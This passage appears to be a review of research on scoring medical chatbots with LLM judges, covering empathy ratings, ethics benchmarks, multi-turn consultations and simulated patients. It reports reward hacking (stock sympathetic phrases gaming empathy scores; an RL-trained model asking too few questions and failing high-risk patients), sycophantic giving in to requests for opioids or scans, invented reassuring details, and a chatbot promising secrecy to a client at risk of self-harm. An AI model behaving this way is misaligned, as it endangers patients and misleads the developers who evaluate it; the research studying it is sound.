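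She and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5 Flash was too weak to judge a stronger model. The choice of judge matters. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Biased Oracle*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 write short speeches telling a patient about a diagnosis and rate all the speeches for empathy. The correlation between the two models' ratings was below 0.5. GPT-4o rated its own speeches significantly higher than human raters did, while Claude's ratings of the same speeches didn't differ significantly from the humans'. Both models' ratings were further from the human average when the humans disagreed about a speech. There were only four human raters, all from the research team, so these results are tentative.

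### Editing physicians' replies for empathy

Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Collaboration*, had four language models edit physicians' replies to sound more empathetic while keeping the medical content, rather than write new replies. They used 163 messages from men who had undergone surgery for prostate cancer, along with the physicians' real replies, which averaged 66 words.

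Two judges, Qwen3 and Llama 3, then compared the versions. An earlier method made the judge pick the more empathetic of two replies, even if both were equally so. Luo and colleagues added a tie as a third option. To check this three-way ranking, they asked three patients who had had the same operation to compare physicians' replies with AI-written ones. The judges' agreement with the patients was 0.57 and 0.55. In a previous paper, agreement between people and the two-way method was 0.23. The 0.23 comes from different data, so the third option may not account for all of the improvement, and three patients is a very small sample.

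Both judges chose the edited reply over the physician's in over 90% of cases, whichever model had done the editing. They agreed much less when a language model had written or edited both replies. Mistral, one of the four models, also answered the patients' messages directly. Qwen3 rated Mistral's edited reply more empathetic than its direct answer in 54% of cases and less empathetic in 7%. Llama 3 rated the edited reply more empathetic in 25% and less empathetic in 75%. The judges reliably distinguished a terse reply from a warm one, but their ratings conflicted when both replies were warm. Reinforcement learning depends on this harder comparison because it ranks several replies by the same model.

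Two other studies point to the same limit. In Ruben and colleagues' study, trained coders checked each reply for 13 features, including validation, reassurance and praise for seeking help. These features explained 62% of the variation in readers' empathy ratings of physicians' replies, but only 22% for ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's replies varied more than the physicians' in how much validation and reassurance they contained, so uniformity in those features doesn't explain the weaker relationship.

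Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026), in *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, used a program that labels a text with its main emotion. On questions from an online consultation service, it labeled 33% of physicians' replies and 92% of GPT-5's as "caring". A score based on this label would separate GPT-5 from the physicians but could hardly distinguish one GPT-5 reply from another. The label also didn't track patients' preferences closely in a second set of texts, taken from US government health websites. On average, patients rated the emotional tone of answers that the model Mixtral wrote when prompted for empathy at 4.8 out of 5, and that of its rewrites of the original texts at 4.6, but the program labeled 53% of the answers and 76.5% of the rewrites as "caring".

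#### Whether the facts survived

Luo and colleagues also checked whether editing changed the medical content. A program split each reply into separate facts and computed two figures:

- **Fact recall:** the share of the physician's facts that the edited reply keeps.
- **Fact precision:** the share of the edited reply's facts that the physician's reply supports.

Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 92% of the physicians' facts when it edited their replies (recall), and the original supported 91% of the facts in its edited versions (precision). The other three models lost about a fifth of the physicians' facts, and between 21% and 25% of the facts in their edited replies had no support in the original. The true error rates are probably somewhat lower, because people who checked a sample of the program's results confirmed 84% of the additions and 73% of the losses it had flagged.

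Two urologists read the 163 replies that Llama 3.1 had edited and found problems in 32. The most common was a suggestion to arrange follow-up that the physician hadn't recommended. Others included false reassurance and unrequested advice, such as a tip to use a more cushioned bicycle seat.

Asking for more empathy produced more unsupported additions. When the instructions to Gemini changed from "empathic" to "extreme empathic", precision fell from 0.91 to 0.78, while recall stayed about the same. Using an empathy score alone as a reward could therefore lead a model to invent reassuring details. Stricter editing rules raised Gemini's precision from 0.89 to 0.93 on the small group of questions that didn't require the patient's records, but they generally made replies seem less empathetic. Across all the messages, both judges, Llama 3 and Qwen3, clearly preferred the freer edits when Llama 3.1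 or Qwen3 was the editor. When Gemini or Mistral was the editor, Llama 3 still preferred the freer edits, but Qwen3 slightly preferred the stricter ones.

### Stock phrases and the composite reward

A sentence such as "I understand how worrying this must be" may be weak evidence of empathy for a judge that reads only the text, because a chatbot can open any reply with it even if it has detected nothing about the patient. The sentence is still a sign of warmth and often appears in replies that people rate highly.

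Judges don't always reward such phrases. When a physician's reply in Luo and colleagues' study was already empathetic, an edit that only added "I understand your concerns" usually resulted in a tie. In a few cases, the judge chose the physician's version because the edit had removed a personal detail, such as a reference to an earlier conversation. However, those judges were comparing replies from models that hadn't been trained on their verdicts.

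In training, the incentive to use stock phrases can be strong even if empathy has a small weight. Suppose a composite reward gives medical content a weight of 0.9 and empathy 0.1, with both scored from 0 to 1. A stock phrase that raises the empathy score from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.05 to the reward. To gain as much from medical content, the model would have to raise that score by about 0.056, which is far harder to learn than a stock phrase because it may require asking a better question or avoiding a mistake.

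If a judge gives every reply full marks, the empathy term has no effect on training, whatever its weight, because only differences between replies count. The developer would see a high empathy score and might assume that the reward was maintaining it.

A reward that leaves out empathy can discourage it. A sympathetic sentence contains no medical concepts, so it adds nothing to a concept-overlap score, and under a length limit it takes up space that could have gone to content that scores points. For example, Doctor-R1's empathy rating fell when its developers removed the weights for empathy and humility.

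Narrower questions would probably make the empathy term harder to game. One such question is "Does the reply respond to the parent's fear of having waited too long?" A stock phrase wouldn't satisfy it, and it concerns something visible in the text, which is where Gemini agreed best with experts. Developers would still need to ask patients how the replies to their own messages made them feel. Before training, developers could also add the same sympathetic sentence to a set of replies, including some to patients who had expressed no worry, and see how much the score rises.

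## Whether ethical conduct can be scored automatically

A chatbot's reply can be kind and medically correct but still unethical. Clinicians often discuss medical ethics using four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress popularized in 1979: respecting patients' choices (autonomy), doing good (beneficence), avoiding harm (non-maleficence) and treating people fairly (justice). To follow them, a chatbot must accept that a competent adult may refuse treatment, and explain the risks and alternatives before a patient decides, as informed consent requires. It should also admit uncertainty, protect private information and refuse requests that would harm someone.

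Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her mother, who has advanced cancer and is thinking clearly, has decided to stop chemotherapy but hasn't told her son. The woman asks for a message to both of them that will change her mother's mind. She wants it to leave out the side effects and promise another year of life. The chatbot writes the message, then warns her that chemotherapy can cause serious infections and that a fever needs urgent attention. It adds that it isn't a doctor and that the family should talk to the oncologist.

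A safety score that counts warnings and disclaimers would give this reply full marks. Yet the message pressures a competent adult to reverse her decision, hides risks she needs to know about, promises a year that nobody can guarantee, and tells her son something she had kept private. The chatbot should have refused to write it. A better reply might acknowledge the daughter's fear and help her ask her mother what led to the decision, but the same score would give that reply no marks if it contained no warnings or disclaimers.

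### Counting refusals and adding caution

Automatic counts of refusals can depend heavily on the counting method. *PsychEthicsBench* (Shen, Fong and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 language models 2,612 open-ended questions based on Australian ethics codes for psychologists and psychiatrists. It counted refusals both with a program that searches for typical refusal phrases and with GPT-5-mini as a judge. For SQPsychLLM-8B, a model trained on therapy conversations, the program counted 97.4% of replies as refusals and the judge counted 1.2%. A phrase such as "I'm sorry" can open a refusal or a sympathetic reply, which may explain some of the difference.

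The judge rated only 9.7% of this model's replies ethical, partly because fewer than half passed a basic quality check and partly because the model often posed as a qualified professional. Qwen2.5-14B had the highest share of ethical replies, 84.8%, although the program detected refusals in fewer of its replies (72.5%). GPT-5-mini also supplied the ethics verdicts, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A simple safety score would also count some of the violations as good conduct. For example, one reply to a question set in Australia recommended a suicide hotline that operates in the United States.

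Instructing a model to avoid harm can make its replies less respectful of patients' choices. In *MedConstBench*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had ten language models answer 400 clinical dilemmas with and without a "first, do no harm" instruction. The other nine models scored each reply from 0 to 2 on each of the four principles. On average, the instruction raised the score for avoiding harm from 1.77 to 1.80 but lowered the score for autonomy from 1.64 to 1.58. Autonomy scores fell for eight models, whereas an instruction based on World Health Organization guidance, which stresses patients' choices, raised them for nine. The effects of the safety instruction are small and depend on automated scores, but they suggest that one safety score can't represent both principles.

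### Agreement with an average

*PrinciplismQA* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores ethical reasoning more directly. Its 1,466 open-ended questions come from case commentaries in the *AMA Journal of Ethics*. Language models extracted the ethical considerations from each commentary, and medical experts reviewed and corrected them, leaving three to eight key points per case. An LLM judge gives an answer 1 point for each key point it covers fully and 0.5 for each it covers partly. In one case, discharging and restraining the patient are both defensible, so much of the score depends on whether the answer identifies the conflict between the patient's choice and safety and compares the two options.

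To check the automated judge, three clinical experts who hadn't worked on those questions graded 480 answers, covering 1,516 key points. The intraclass correlation was 0.67 among the experts and 0.71 between the automated pipeline and their average score. Hong and colleagues conclude that the pipeline agrees with the experts slightly more than the experts agree with one another.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the pipeline had the same advantage as the MedHELM jury: its target was an average, in which the experts' individual errors partly cancel out. The size of this advantage is easy to estimate. An ICC of 0.67 means that 67% of the variance in one expert's scores comes from the answers, and 33% from error. Averaging three experts cuts the error to 0.33 / 3, or 0.11. If a fourth expert were equally reliable and made independent errors, the ICC between that expert and the average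 would be about

2 × 0.67 / (1 + 0.67 + 0.11) = 0.75

The pipeline's 0.71 is slightly below this, though the difference may be noise. It is still a good result for material on which experts often disagree. But this judge was given a list of what to look for, as were the judges that did well at finding omissions. Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that a judge may score fluent writing as if it were good reasoning.

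### Giving in and evading

Whether a chatbot refuses a harmful request is easier to observe. In *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), simulated patients pressed 19 language models for care that guidelines advise against: opioids for ordinary back pain, antibiotics for viral sinusitis, or a CT scan for a low-risk headache. The models, playing the doctor, gave in at rates ranging from 0% to 100%.

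A jury of GPT-4o mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted each of the 1,425 conversations into one of four categories by majority vote. Two physicians independently sorted 95 of them. The jury's kappa on whether the model gave in was 0.957 with one physician and 0.936 with the other. The kappa between the physicians was also 0.936.

The jury did worse on "avoidance", the category for replies that don't address the request directly or don't give clear guidance. The two physicians put 5.3% and 10.5% of the conversations in this category, but the jury put none there. It labeled 55.8% as appropriate refusals, while the physicians labeled 49.5% and 44.2% that way, so it probably counted most of the evasions as proper refusals. The difference matters to a patient who asks for a scan and gets only general reassurance, because the doctor has neither refused nor explained why the scan is unnecessary.

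Peng and colleagues trace the missing "avoidance" labels to the voting rule. Gemini labeled 7.4% of the conversations "avoidance", but the other two judges never used that label, so they outvoted it every time. A majority vote removes one judge's occasional mistakes, but it also discards a correct warning if only one judge gives it. A developer could instead send a conversation to a clinician whenever any judge flags it. Gemini's rate falls between the two physicians' rates, but that doesn't show that it flagged the same conversations they did.

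The physicians' percentages also amount to just five and ten conversations, and only the second differs significantly from the jury's zero. But if a developer used this jury's verdicts to reward a chatbot in training, an evasive reply would score as well as a clear refusal, and the chatbot might learn to be vague.

### Professional duties in mental health support

Wang, Jin and colleagues (October 2026), in *When Support Crosses the Line*, tested a wider range of duties. They drew 106 principles from Chinese law, clinical guidelines and professional codes, on matters such as consent, confidentiality and working within one's competence. Each of their 1,058 Chinese-language scenarios puts pressure on one principle. The judge model, Qwen3-32B, receives that principle and the conversation, and decides whether the chatbot's latest reply violates it or another duty.

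Two experts independently assessed 100 conversations and agreed on 92%, with a kappa of 0.83. They then settled their disagreements. Against the resulting verdicts, the judge had an accuracy of 87.0%, a precision of 90.6% and a recall of 89.2%. Those three percentages imply these counts:

| | Judge: violation | Judge: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: violation | 58 | 7 | 65 |
| Experts: no violation | 6 | 29 | 35 |
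| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The judge's kappa is about 0.72. It caught most violations but also flagged 6 of the 35 acceptable conversations. The experts initially disagreed on eight conversations. If one of them conceded each time, the experts matched the final verdict on 96 conversations on average, compared with the judge's 87. This comparison favors the experts because they set the final verdicts, but the judge still seems somewhat less reliable.

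Wang and colleagues also report violations by type of duty. Across seven openly available models, the judge found violations in 87% of scenarios about consent, service arrangements and crises, and in 51% of those about confidentiality. These are failure rates for the chatbots and don't show which duties the judge assesses most accurately.

In one published conversation, a client at risk of self-harm asks the chatbot not to inform their parents. The chatbot first explains that it may have to act to protect the client, but eventually promises, "I respect your wishes and will not tell them without your consent." This promise is a violation because the client is in danger, although on its own it looks like respect for choice and confidentiality. The judge's instructions named the principle that the scenario was testing, which gave it some help in recognizing the violation.

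### Answer keys and fluent replies

Evaluators can avoid unreliable judges by using multiple-choice questions, but then the answer key has to be right. Li, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *CardioBench*, gave seven language models 215 cardiology ethics questions, each with five options. The models' average accuracy was 17.34%, below the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers warn that this result could come from ambiguous options, errors in the answer key or option order, or faulty processing of the models' answers, as well as from difficult cases or poor reasoning. They call for experts to audit every question before anyone draws strong conclusions.

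All seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored within the range of about 15% to 25% that guessing would normally give on 215 questions. A fault in the test seems more likely than poor reasoning. The older GPT-4.1 scored 74.7% on the multiple-choice ethics questions in *PrinciplismQA*. Those questions test knowledge more than decisions, but a model with that much knowledge should usually be able to rule out some wrong options. An answer key that no longer matched the options would produce about the same scores as guessing, however well the models reasoned.

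*CardioBench* also includes a communication task, in which models explain conditions, discuss consent and answer questions about medicines. An LLM judge rated the overall clinical quality of each reply, and a separate score measured how many of the physicians' key points it covered. On a 100-point scale, the quality rating was on average 52.71 points higher than the coverage score. If the task's published score weights the two equally, as the figures for the emergency management task imply, quality averaged about 88 and coverage about 36.

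The researchers suggest that fluent, empathetic wording may earn credit even when a reply omits parts of informed consent, such as the alternatives to a treatment. This explanation for the gap is plausible, but they didn't test it. The gap was almost as large for emergency management (52.05 points) and treatment plans (48.80), where empathy matters much less to the score. The judge may reward fluent writing in general, or the key points may include details that a good reply can leave out. Researchers could test these explanations by deleting the alternatives from a complete consent explanation, leaving its tone unchanged, and checking whether the overall rating falls.

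### Visible acts and competing duties

These results seem to fit a pattern in which judges do well at identifying acts that are visible in the text, such as agreeing to prescribe an opioid, and worse at weighing conflicting duties. This is reasonable to expect, because the right balance between two duties depends on the patient's situation.

The dilemmas in *MedConstBench* bear on this question most directly, because the researchers selected them for conflicts between principles. Three annotators scored 100 items from the study. The rank correlation with their average was 0.59 for a single model judge and 0.76 for a panel of nine, compared with 0.79 between annotators. The single judge fell well short of the annotators' agreement, even though an average is easier to match than one annotator's scores. But some of the judges were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Yang and colleagues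 don't describe the annotators as clinicians. The judges agreed with one another least on justice (weighted kappa 0.62) and most on autonomy (0.70). That difference is small, and agreement between judges doesn't show that their scores are correct.

Moral weighing can also become easier to grade if experts specify what it should include. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas from healthcare, business and other areas, with rubrics written by experts in moral philosophy. Nearly a quarter of the criteria concern how an answer relates moral considerations to one another. When two experts judged whether answers met the criteria, they agreed with a kappa of 0.75. The best automated judge, GPT-5, had a macro-F1 of at least 0.77 for every model and type of dilemma checked. GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.71 on HealthBench's consensus criteria, but the two benchmarks' criteria are too different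 for a close comparison.

The rubrics in *MoReBench* didn't seem to favor a particular conclusion either. For 30 dilemmas, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite choices, and the two sets of arguments scored an average of 0.53 and 0.55. This is encouraging for automated scoring, but the macro-F1 combines all the criteria, so it could hide weaker performance on the criteria about weighing.

The studies don't establish the pattern because none of them compares judges with clinicians on both visible acts and competing duties in the same replies. *SycoEval-EM* comes closest, but evasion is a subtle act rather than a conflict of duties, and the voting rule explains at least part of the jury's failure. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that judges can often check whether a reply fulfills an ethical duty once someone has specified what the duty requires in that case.

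Matching verdicts can rest on different reasons, so *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) measures agreement on moral verdicts separately from agreement on the reasons for them. To test whether an automated judge weighs competing considerations, researchers could keep the chatbot's reply the same and change the case. Suppose a 17-year-old asks a chatbot to keep something from her parents, and it promises it will. In one version she has asked about contraception, and in the other she plans to take an overdose. Most clinicians would probably accept the promise in the first case and reject it in the second. If a judge that hasn't been given the relevant principle scores both replies the same, it is probably responding to the promise without weighing it against the danger.

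## Whether scores for single replies predict the quality of a whole conversation

Suppose a 56-year-old man tells a chatbot about a burning feeling in his chest. The chatbot asks how long he has had it and whether food makes it worse. He answers that it began three weeks ago, that it comes mostly when he climbs the stairs at work, and that his father died at 56. The chatbot explains that stomach acid often causes a burning feeling behind the breastbone, and asks which medicines he takes. He says he takes ibuprofen for a sore knee. The chatbot correctly says that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach, suggests asking a pharmacist about alternatives, and asks again how long he has had the burning. He repeats that it began three weeks ago. The chatbot ends the conversation by recommending smaller meals and an antacid.

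Every statement is true, the tone is polite and the questions are relevant, so a judge that reads one reply at a time could give all four replies high marks. But chest discomfort that comes on with exertion can be angina, a sign of narrowed heart arteries. The chatbot settled on stomach acid as the cause after one answer and ignored the patient's remark about his father, which suggested both a family risk and a fear. It also asked the same question twice and never told him when to see a doctor. A judge scoring each reply alone can't tell that a question repeats an earlier one or that the whole conversation lacks a follow-up plan.

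### How software scores a dialogue

One approach, used in Doctor-R1's reward, is to rate each turn in light of the conversation so far. A judge with this history can detect a repeated question or an ignored remark. It is less likely to detect a missing follow-up plan, because no particular turn required one. Averaging the turn scores also makes a serious lapse less visible, since nine turns rated 5 and one rated 1 average 4.6.

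Another approach is to score the final answer. Oh, Park and Kim (2025), in *AutoMedic*, turn medical exam questions into simulated patients. The model under test plays the doctor. It can question the patient and request test results for up to 20 turns, and then it answers the original multiple-choice question. Its accuracy score is

accuracy score = C × (C / Q)

C is the share of cases a model gets right after a conversation, and Q is the share it gets right when given the whole case at once. A model with C = 0.60 and Q = 0.80 scores 0.45, while one with 0.60 for both scores 0.60. The second model scores higher because its accuracy doesn't drop in conversation, although both models are right equally often after a conversation. Neither figure shows whether the model asked the right questions or guessed well from the options.

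*AutoMedic* also scores efficiency, as 100 divided by the average number of words the doctor uses per turn, or 0 if the final answer is wrong. This discourages long lists of questions, but also sympathetic remarks. Turns of 20 words earn 5 points, and adding a 10-word acknowledgment of the patient's fear to each turn lowers the score to 3.3. For empathy, the simulated patient rates the doctor from 1 to 5 after the conversation. The simulated patient is a language model with no real illness, so its rating is another LLM judge's score.

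*AIPatient Arena* (Niu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) deducts points for faults. It uses simulated patients built from the hospital records of 437 people. The model being tested asks one question at a time for up to 15 turns, then writes a summary, a diagnosis and a drug plan. GPT-5 checks the results for listed faults in eight areas. Each area is scored out of 5, and the deductions in each are capped. In the overall score, diagnosis has a weight of 0.25, medication safety 0.20, professional conduct 0.05 and the other five areas 0.10 each.

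This method detects several of the faults in the consultation about chest pain. All 12 models scored at least 4.43 for questioning skill, yet they failed to follow up uncertain answers in about 90% to 99% of cases. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 3.76, and a repetition rate of only 1%, but it failed to cover the patient's medical history 93% of the time. Because of the weights, a failure can still have little effect on the overall score. In one published example, the patient expressed fear or distress three times and the model never acknowledged it. The model scored 3 out of 5 for conduct, which lowers the overall score by just 0.10.

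Niu and colleagues asked 20 medical experts how well GPT-5's assessments of 120 consultations matched their own judgment. The median rating was at least 4.20 out of 5 for every area and model. But the experts saw GPT-5's assessments when they answered, and it is easier to accept a plausible assessment than to reach the same one independently. The ratings therefore don't show how the experts would have scored the consultations on their own.

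*MEDPI* (Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues, 2026) uses the most detailed of these methods, applying it to 7,097 conversations between nine models and 366 simulated patients. A judge rates each conversation from 1 to 4 on up to 105 dimensions, some of which apply only to certain kinds of visit. This detail helps identify specific weaknesses. OpenAI's models did best in every broad area except communication, but they scored 20% or less on managing questions, pacing the conversation and avoiding redundancy.

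However, the 105 scores aren't independent. For each group of dimensions, the judge, a Google Gemini 2.5 model, first writes an imaginary committee discussion and then uses it to score every dimension in the group. If the judge misreads the conversation in that discussion, all those scores can be wrong. Language models also played the patients, the doctors and the judges, and Fajardo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how well the scores match medical experts' opinions.

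### Judges and experts on complete counseling sessions

In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) compared four LLM judges with 15 counseling experts on whole conversations. The conversations were 18 counseling sessions in Japanese, in which language models played both counselor and client. The experts rated the sessions from 1 to 5 on five qualities, with eight to ten ratings per session, and the LLM judges scored each session three times. The qualities came mostly from motivational interviewing, a method in which the counselor helps clients voice their own reasons for change. One of them, "softening sustain talk", is how well the counselor responds when a client argues for staying the same.

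The experts' average for overall quality was about 2.95, and every judge was more generous:

| Judge | Overall quality, compared with experts | Softening sustain talk, compared with experts | Average distance from experts, all five qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +1.93 | +1.50 | 1.21 |
| GPT-5.5 | +1.53 | +1.18 | 1.04 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +1.37 | +0.99 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +1.17 | +0.93 | 0.60 |

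Gemini gave the sessions an average of 4.88 out of 5 for overall quality, which leaves almost no room to separate a good session from a poor one. GPT-5.5's scores were also uniformly high. Some judges gave nearly the same scores on every run, but those scores were no closer to the experts' scores.

As a judge, Claude Opus 4.8 gave average scores within 0.1 points of the experts' for partnership and for drawing out the client's reasons for change, but its average for the session overall was 1.17 points higher than theirs. A developer who had checked it only on those two qualities would have trusted its overall scores too much.

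The experts weren't trained together on the scale, and Kiuchi and colleagues don't treat the experts' average rating as free of error. Still, a few strict experts are unlikely to explain a gap of more than a point with all four judges. The sessions came from models available in early 2024, and the gap might be smaller for better counselors, since the experts might also rate their sessions near the top of the scale.

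### Training on the result of a conversation

Scoring the conversation as a whole doesn't prevent reward hacking. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, on simulated cases. The model starts with almost no information, asks about findings one at a time and then chooses an action. Its reward is

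reward = value of the action for this patient − 0.03 × number of questions

An action worth 0.90 earns 0.81 if it comes after three questions. The researchers wrote the simulator, so they could calculate the best possible strategy, which averages about 3.9 questions per case in the diagnosis task.

They also tested a reward with extra credit for useful questions. The credit is proportional to how much each answer reduces uncertainty about the patient's condition, measured as entropy. It applied only in training, so the rewards in this table are comparable within each task:

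| Task and training | Average reward | Average reward, high-risk cases | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis** (2 of 60 cases high-risk) | | | |
| Before training | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Trained on the result only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Trained with credit for useful questions | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |
| **Medication refills** (7 of 60 cases high-risk) | | | |
| After learning from examples | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
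| Then trained on the result only | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
| Then trained with credit for useful questions | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

In both tasks, training on the result alone raised the average reward, but the model asked fewer questions and did worse on high-risk patients. In one emergency case with abdominal pain, the best strategy is to ask four questions and start emergency treatment, which gives a reward of 0.83. The trained model most often asked one question and admitted the patient, which gave a reward of 0.17.

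Such failures barely change the average. In the diagnosis task, the loss on high-risk cases was 0.062, but only two of the 60 cases were high-risk, so it lowered the overall average by just 0.002. The gain on the other cases was many times larger.

Murphy and Saenz stress that two cases are too few to estimate how much high-risk performance fell. The refill task has seven cases and shows a larger fall, but the result comes from a single training run. The patients are also artificial, each finding is either present or absent, and the researchers chose the value of each action. The study is best read as a demonstration of how training on a correct outcome score can lead a model to stop asking questions too soon.

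Credit for useful questions helped in diagnosis but didn't protect high-risk patients in the refill task. The size of the credit also needs tuning. In a third task, which involved dosing a blood thinner, the best strategy asks about 2.8 questions. The trained model asked 1.2 with a small credit, 2.7 with a medium one and 4.1 with a large one.

### A chatbot that pleased the judge but not its users

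In *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers*, Garg, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested Carebot, a chatbot for people aged 18 to 25 who look after an ill relative or friend. They built it by fine-tuning Google's Gemma-3-27B on 9,500 conversations that another model, GLM 5.2, had written. They tested it first with automated scores and experts, and then with young caregivers.

Carebot mostly did better than the original Gemma in the early tests. It scored higher on three of five measures of similarity to reference replies, including ROUGE-L (0.195 against 0.157). GLM 5.2, acting as judge, chose Carebot's reply in 39 of the 46 pairs where swapping the order of the replies didn't change its verdict. Three well-being experts also preferred Carebot, and reviewers described its replies as warmer and less templated.

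Then 90 young people in India each talked to one of the two versions, 45 per version, about topics they chose. They rated Carebot 7.38 out of 10 on average and the original 7.44, which is not a meaningful difference. More users found Carebot too practical (49%, compared with 13% for the original), and more found the original too emotional (47%, compared with 22% for Carebot), though the second difference is less certain statistically.

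Garg and colleagues offer four explanations:

- The early tests scored single replies, whereas users judged whole conversations.
- GLM 5.2 may have favored its own style, because it had written the training conversations.
- The judges and experts read about other people's problems, whereas users brought their own.
- The test messages resembled the training data more than the users' concerns did.

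Some evidence supports favoritism by GLM 5.2. A second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had no part in the training data, chose each version 14 times, although its choice changed with the order in the other 26 pairs. But favoritism can't explain why the experts liked Carebot too. Nobody can isolate the effect of moving from single replies to conversations, because the app didn't store the conversations for later scoring.

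Much of the gap may exist simply because none of the early tests measured whether replies balanced practical advice with emotional support. Both versions also had instructions to be practical and concise, and Carebot may have followed them more closely. The comparison between users is also less reliable because the team assigned people by time slot, not at random, and about seven in ten of the original's users had caregiving duties, compared with about half of Carebot's. One user of the original reported disclosing suicidal thoughts and receiving helplines for the United States and Canada, a failure that none of the early tests could have detected.

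### Simulated patients and real people

Most automated tests of dialogue depend on simulated patients, who may be easier to talk to than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on 165 non-medical tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, and gave more positive feedback than real people did. They also made the systems look more successful than they were with real people. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found much the same across 16 kinds of chatbot use, and also found that simulated users disclosed more background information.

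The habit of volunteering information could matter a great deal in medicine. If a simulated parent mentions unprompted that the feverish baby is six weeks old, a chatbot that never asks about age isn't penalized. Fajardo and colleagues report that their simulated patients were less obliging, becoming confused by jargon and withholding information from a brusque doctor, but they didn't compare these patients with real ones.

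Clinicians' opinions may not be enough to establish whether simulated users are realistic. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a safety test for mental health chatbots, points out that clinicians may compare the simulated conversations with talk therapy, whereas people are usually much more direct with a chatbot. *SIM-UT* (2026) based its simulated users on real conversations with medical triage chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India, and local teams checked them. It still reports that real conversations are longer and more varied than the simulated ones, and concludes that developers need to keep monitoring chatbots after release.

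Real people often begin with a vague message that makes the problem sound minor. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, wrote four such cases and tried each on three models. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. One patient at first mentioned only vomiting and possible food poisoning. None of the models asked about long-term illnesses or regular medicines, and the patient later revealed that they had diabetes and had skipped their insulin. In such a patient, vomiting can be a sign of ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood.

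A first reply that gives sensible advice on fluids, lists warning signs and ends with some questions could score well on a rubric, but Hua and colleagues worry that a sick person might stop reading after the advice. When they instructed the models to ask key questions first, none of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice, but only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illnesses or medicines. The experiment shows that the problem exists, but four cases, each run once per model, are too few to show how common it is.

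Hua and colleagues report a much larger, randomized study by Bean and colleagues (2026), in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. When the researchers tested language models alone, the models identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios. People using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Testing the models alone would have missed this gap of about 60 percentage points. The person may have left out a symptom, the model may not have asked about it, or the person may not have recognized the right suggestion. People with real symptoms might describe them better than participants working from scenarios, or worse if they are ill and frightened.

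Model-only tests can also make chatbots look worse than they are. A study by Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five models on 17 scenarios, using both that study's restricted answer format and ordinary patient messages. On a single case, changing the output format alone could move a model from 0% correct to 100%. Much of the apparent weakness with ordinary messages arose when graders converted free-text answers into one of a few urgency levels.

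### Google's clinic study

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AMIE, Google's experimental chatbot for medical interviews, with real patients. AMIE had done well in earlier studies with actors. In this study, 100 adults chatted with it up to five days before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. A physician watched each conversation live and could stop it. The analysis covers the 98 patients who attended their appointments.

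The physicians never had to stop a conversation, though they commented on three, in one case to correct a message that described a past operation as upcoming. Eight weeks later, reviewers established each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included it, or something very close, in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Physicians who didn't know the source of the treatment plans rated AMIE's about as safe and appropriate as the clinic's, but less practical and less cost-effective.

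Physicians who read the conversations rated AMIE higher than the patients did on how well it understood concerns, addressed them, showed empathy and looked after the patient's welfare. Most patients still rated it favorably, but their ratings tended to be lower than those of the actors who played patients in earlier studies, most clearly for trust. Fewer than half of the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it appeared honest and trustworthy. The simulations may not have predicted this because actors have no private information at stake.

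Two real patients also wanted to discuss something other than the reason recorded for their appointment, which few simulations include. They had to leave the study because one concern was related to pregnancy and the other to mental health, both of which the study excluded.

These results are encouraging, but they come from favorable conditions. Google's parent company funded the study, there was no comparison group, and patients knew that a physician was watching. With no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, so the study couldn't test how AMIE would respond to a man whose chest burns when he climbs the stairs.

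## How to measure the gap between automated scores and clinicians

An audit compares automated scores with clinicians' verdicts on the same answers. A developer most needs to check emergencies, like those that clinic staff screened out before Google's study. Emergencies are uncommon, so a small random sample of conversations may contain hardly any, and the audit can miss the most serious errors unless the developer plans the sample to include emergencies.

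Suppose a developer uses an LLM judge to grade 10,000 real conversations with its chatbot and wants to know how far to trust the judge.

### Collecting the ratings

The developer first draws 200 conversations at random to estimate how well the judge does overall. Real conversations are better than simulated ones here because simulated patients tend to be too cooperative.

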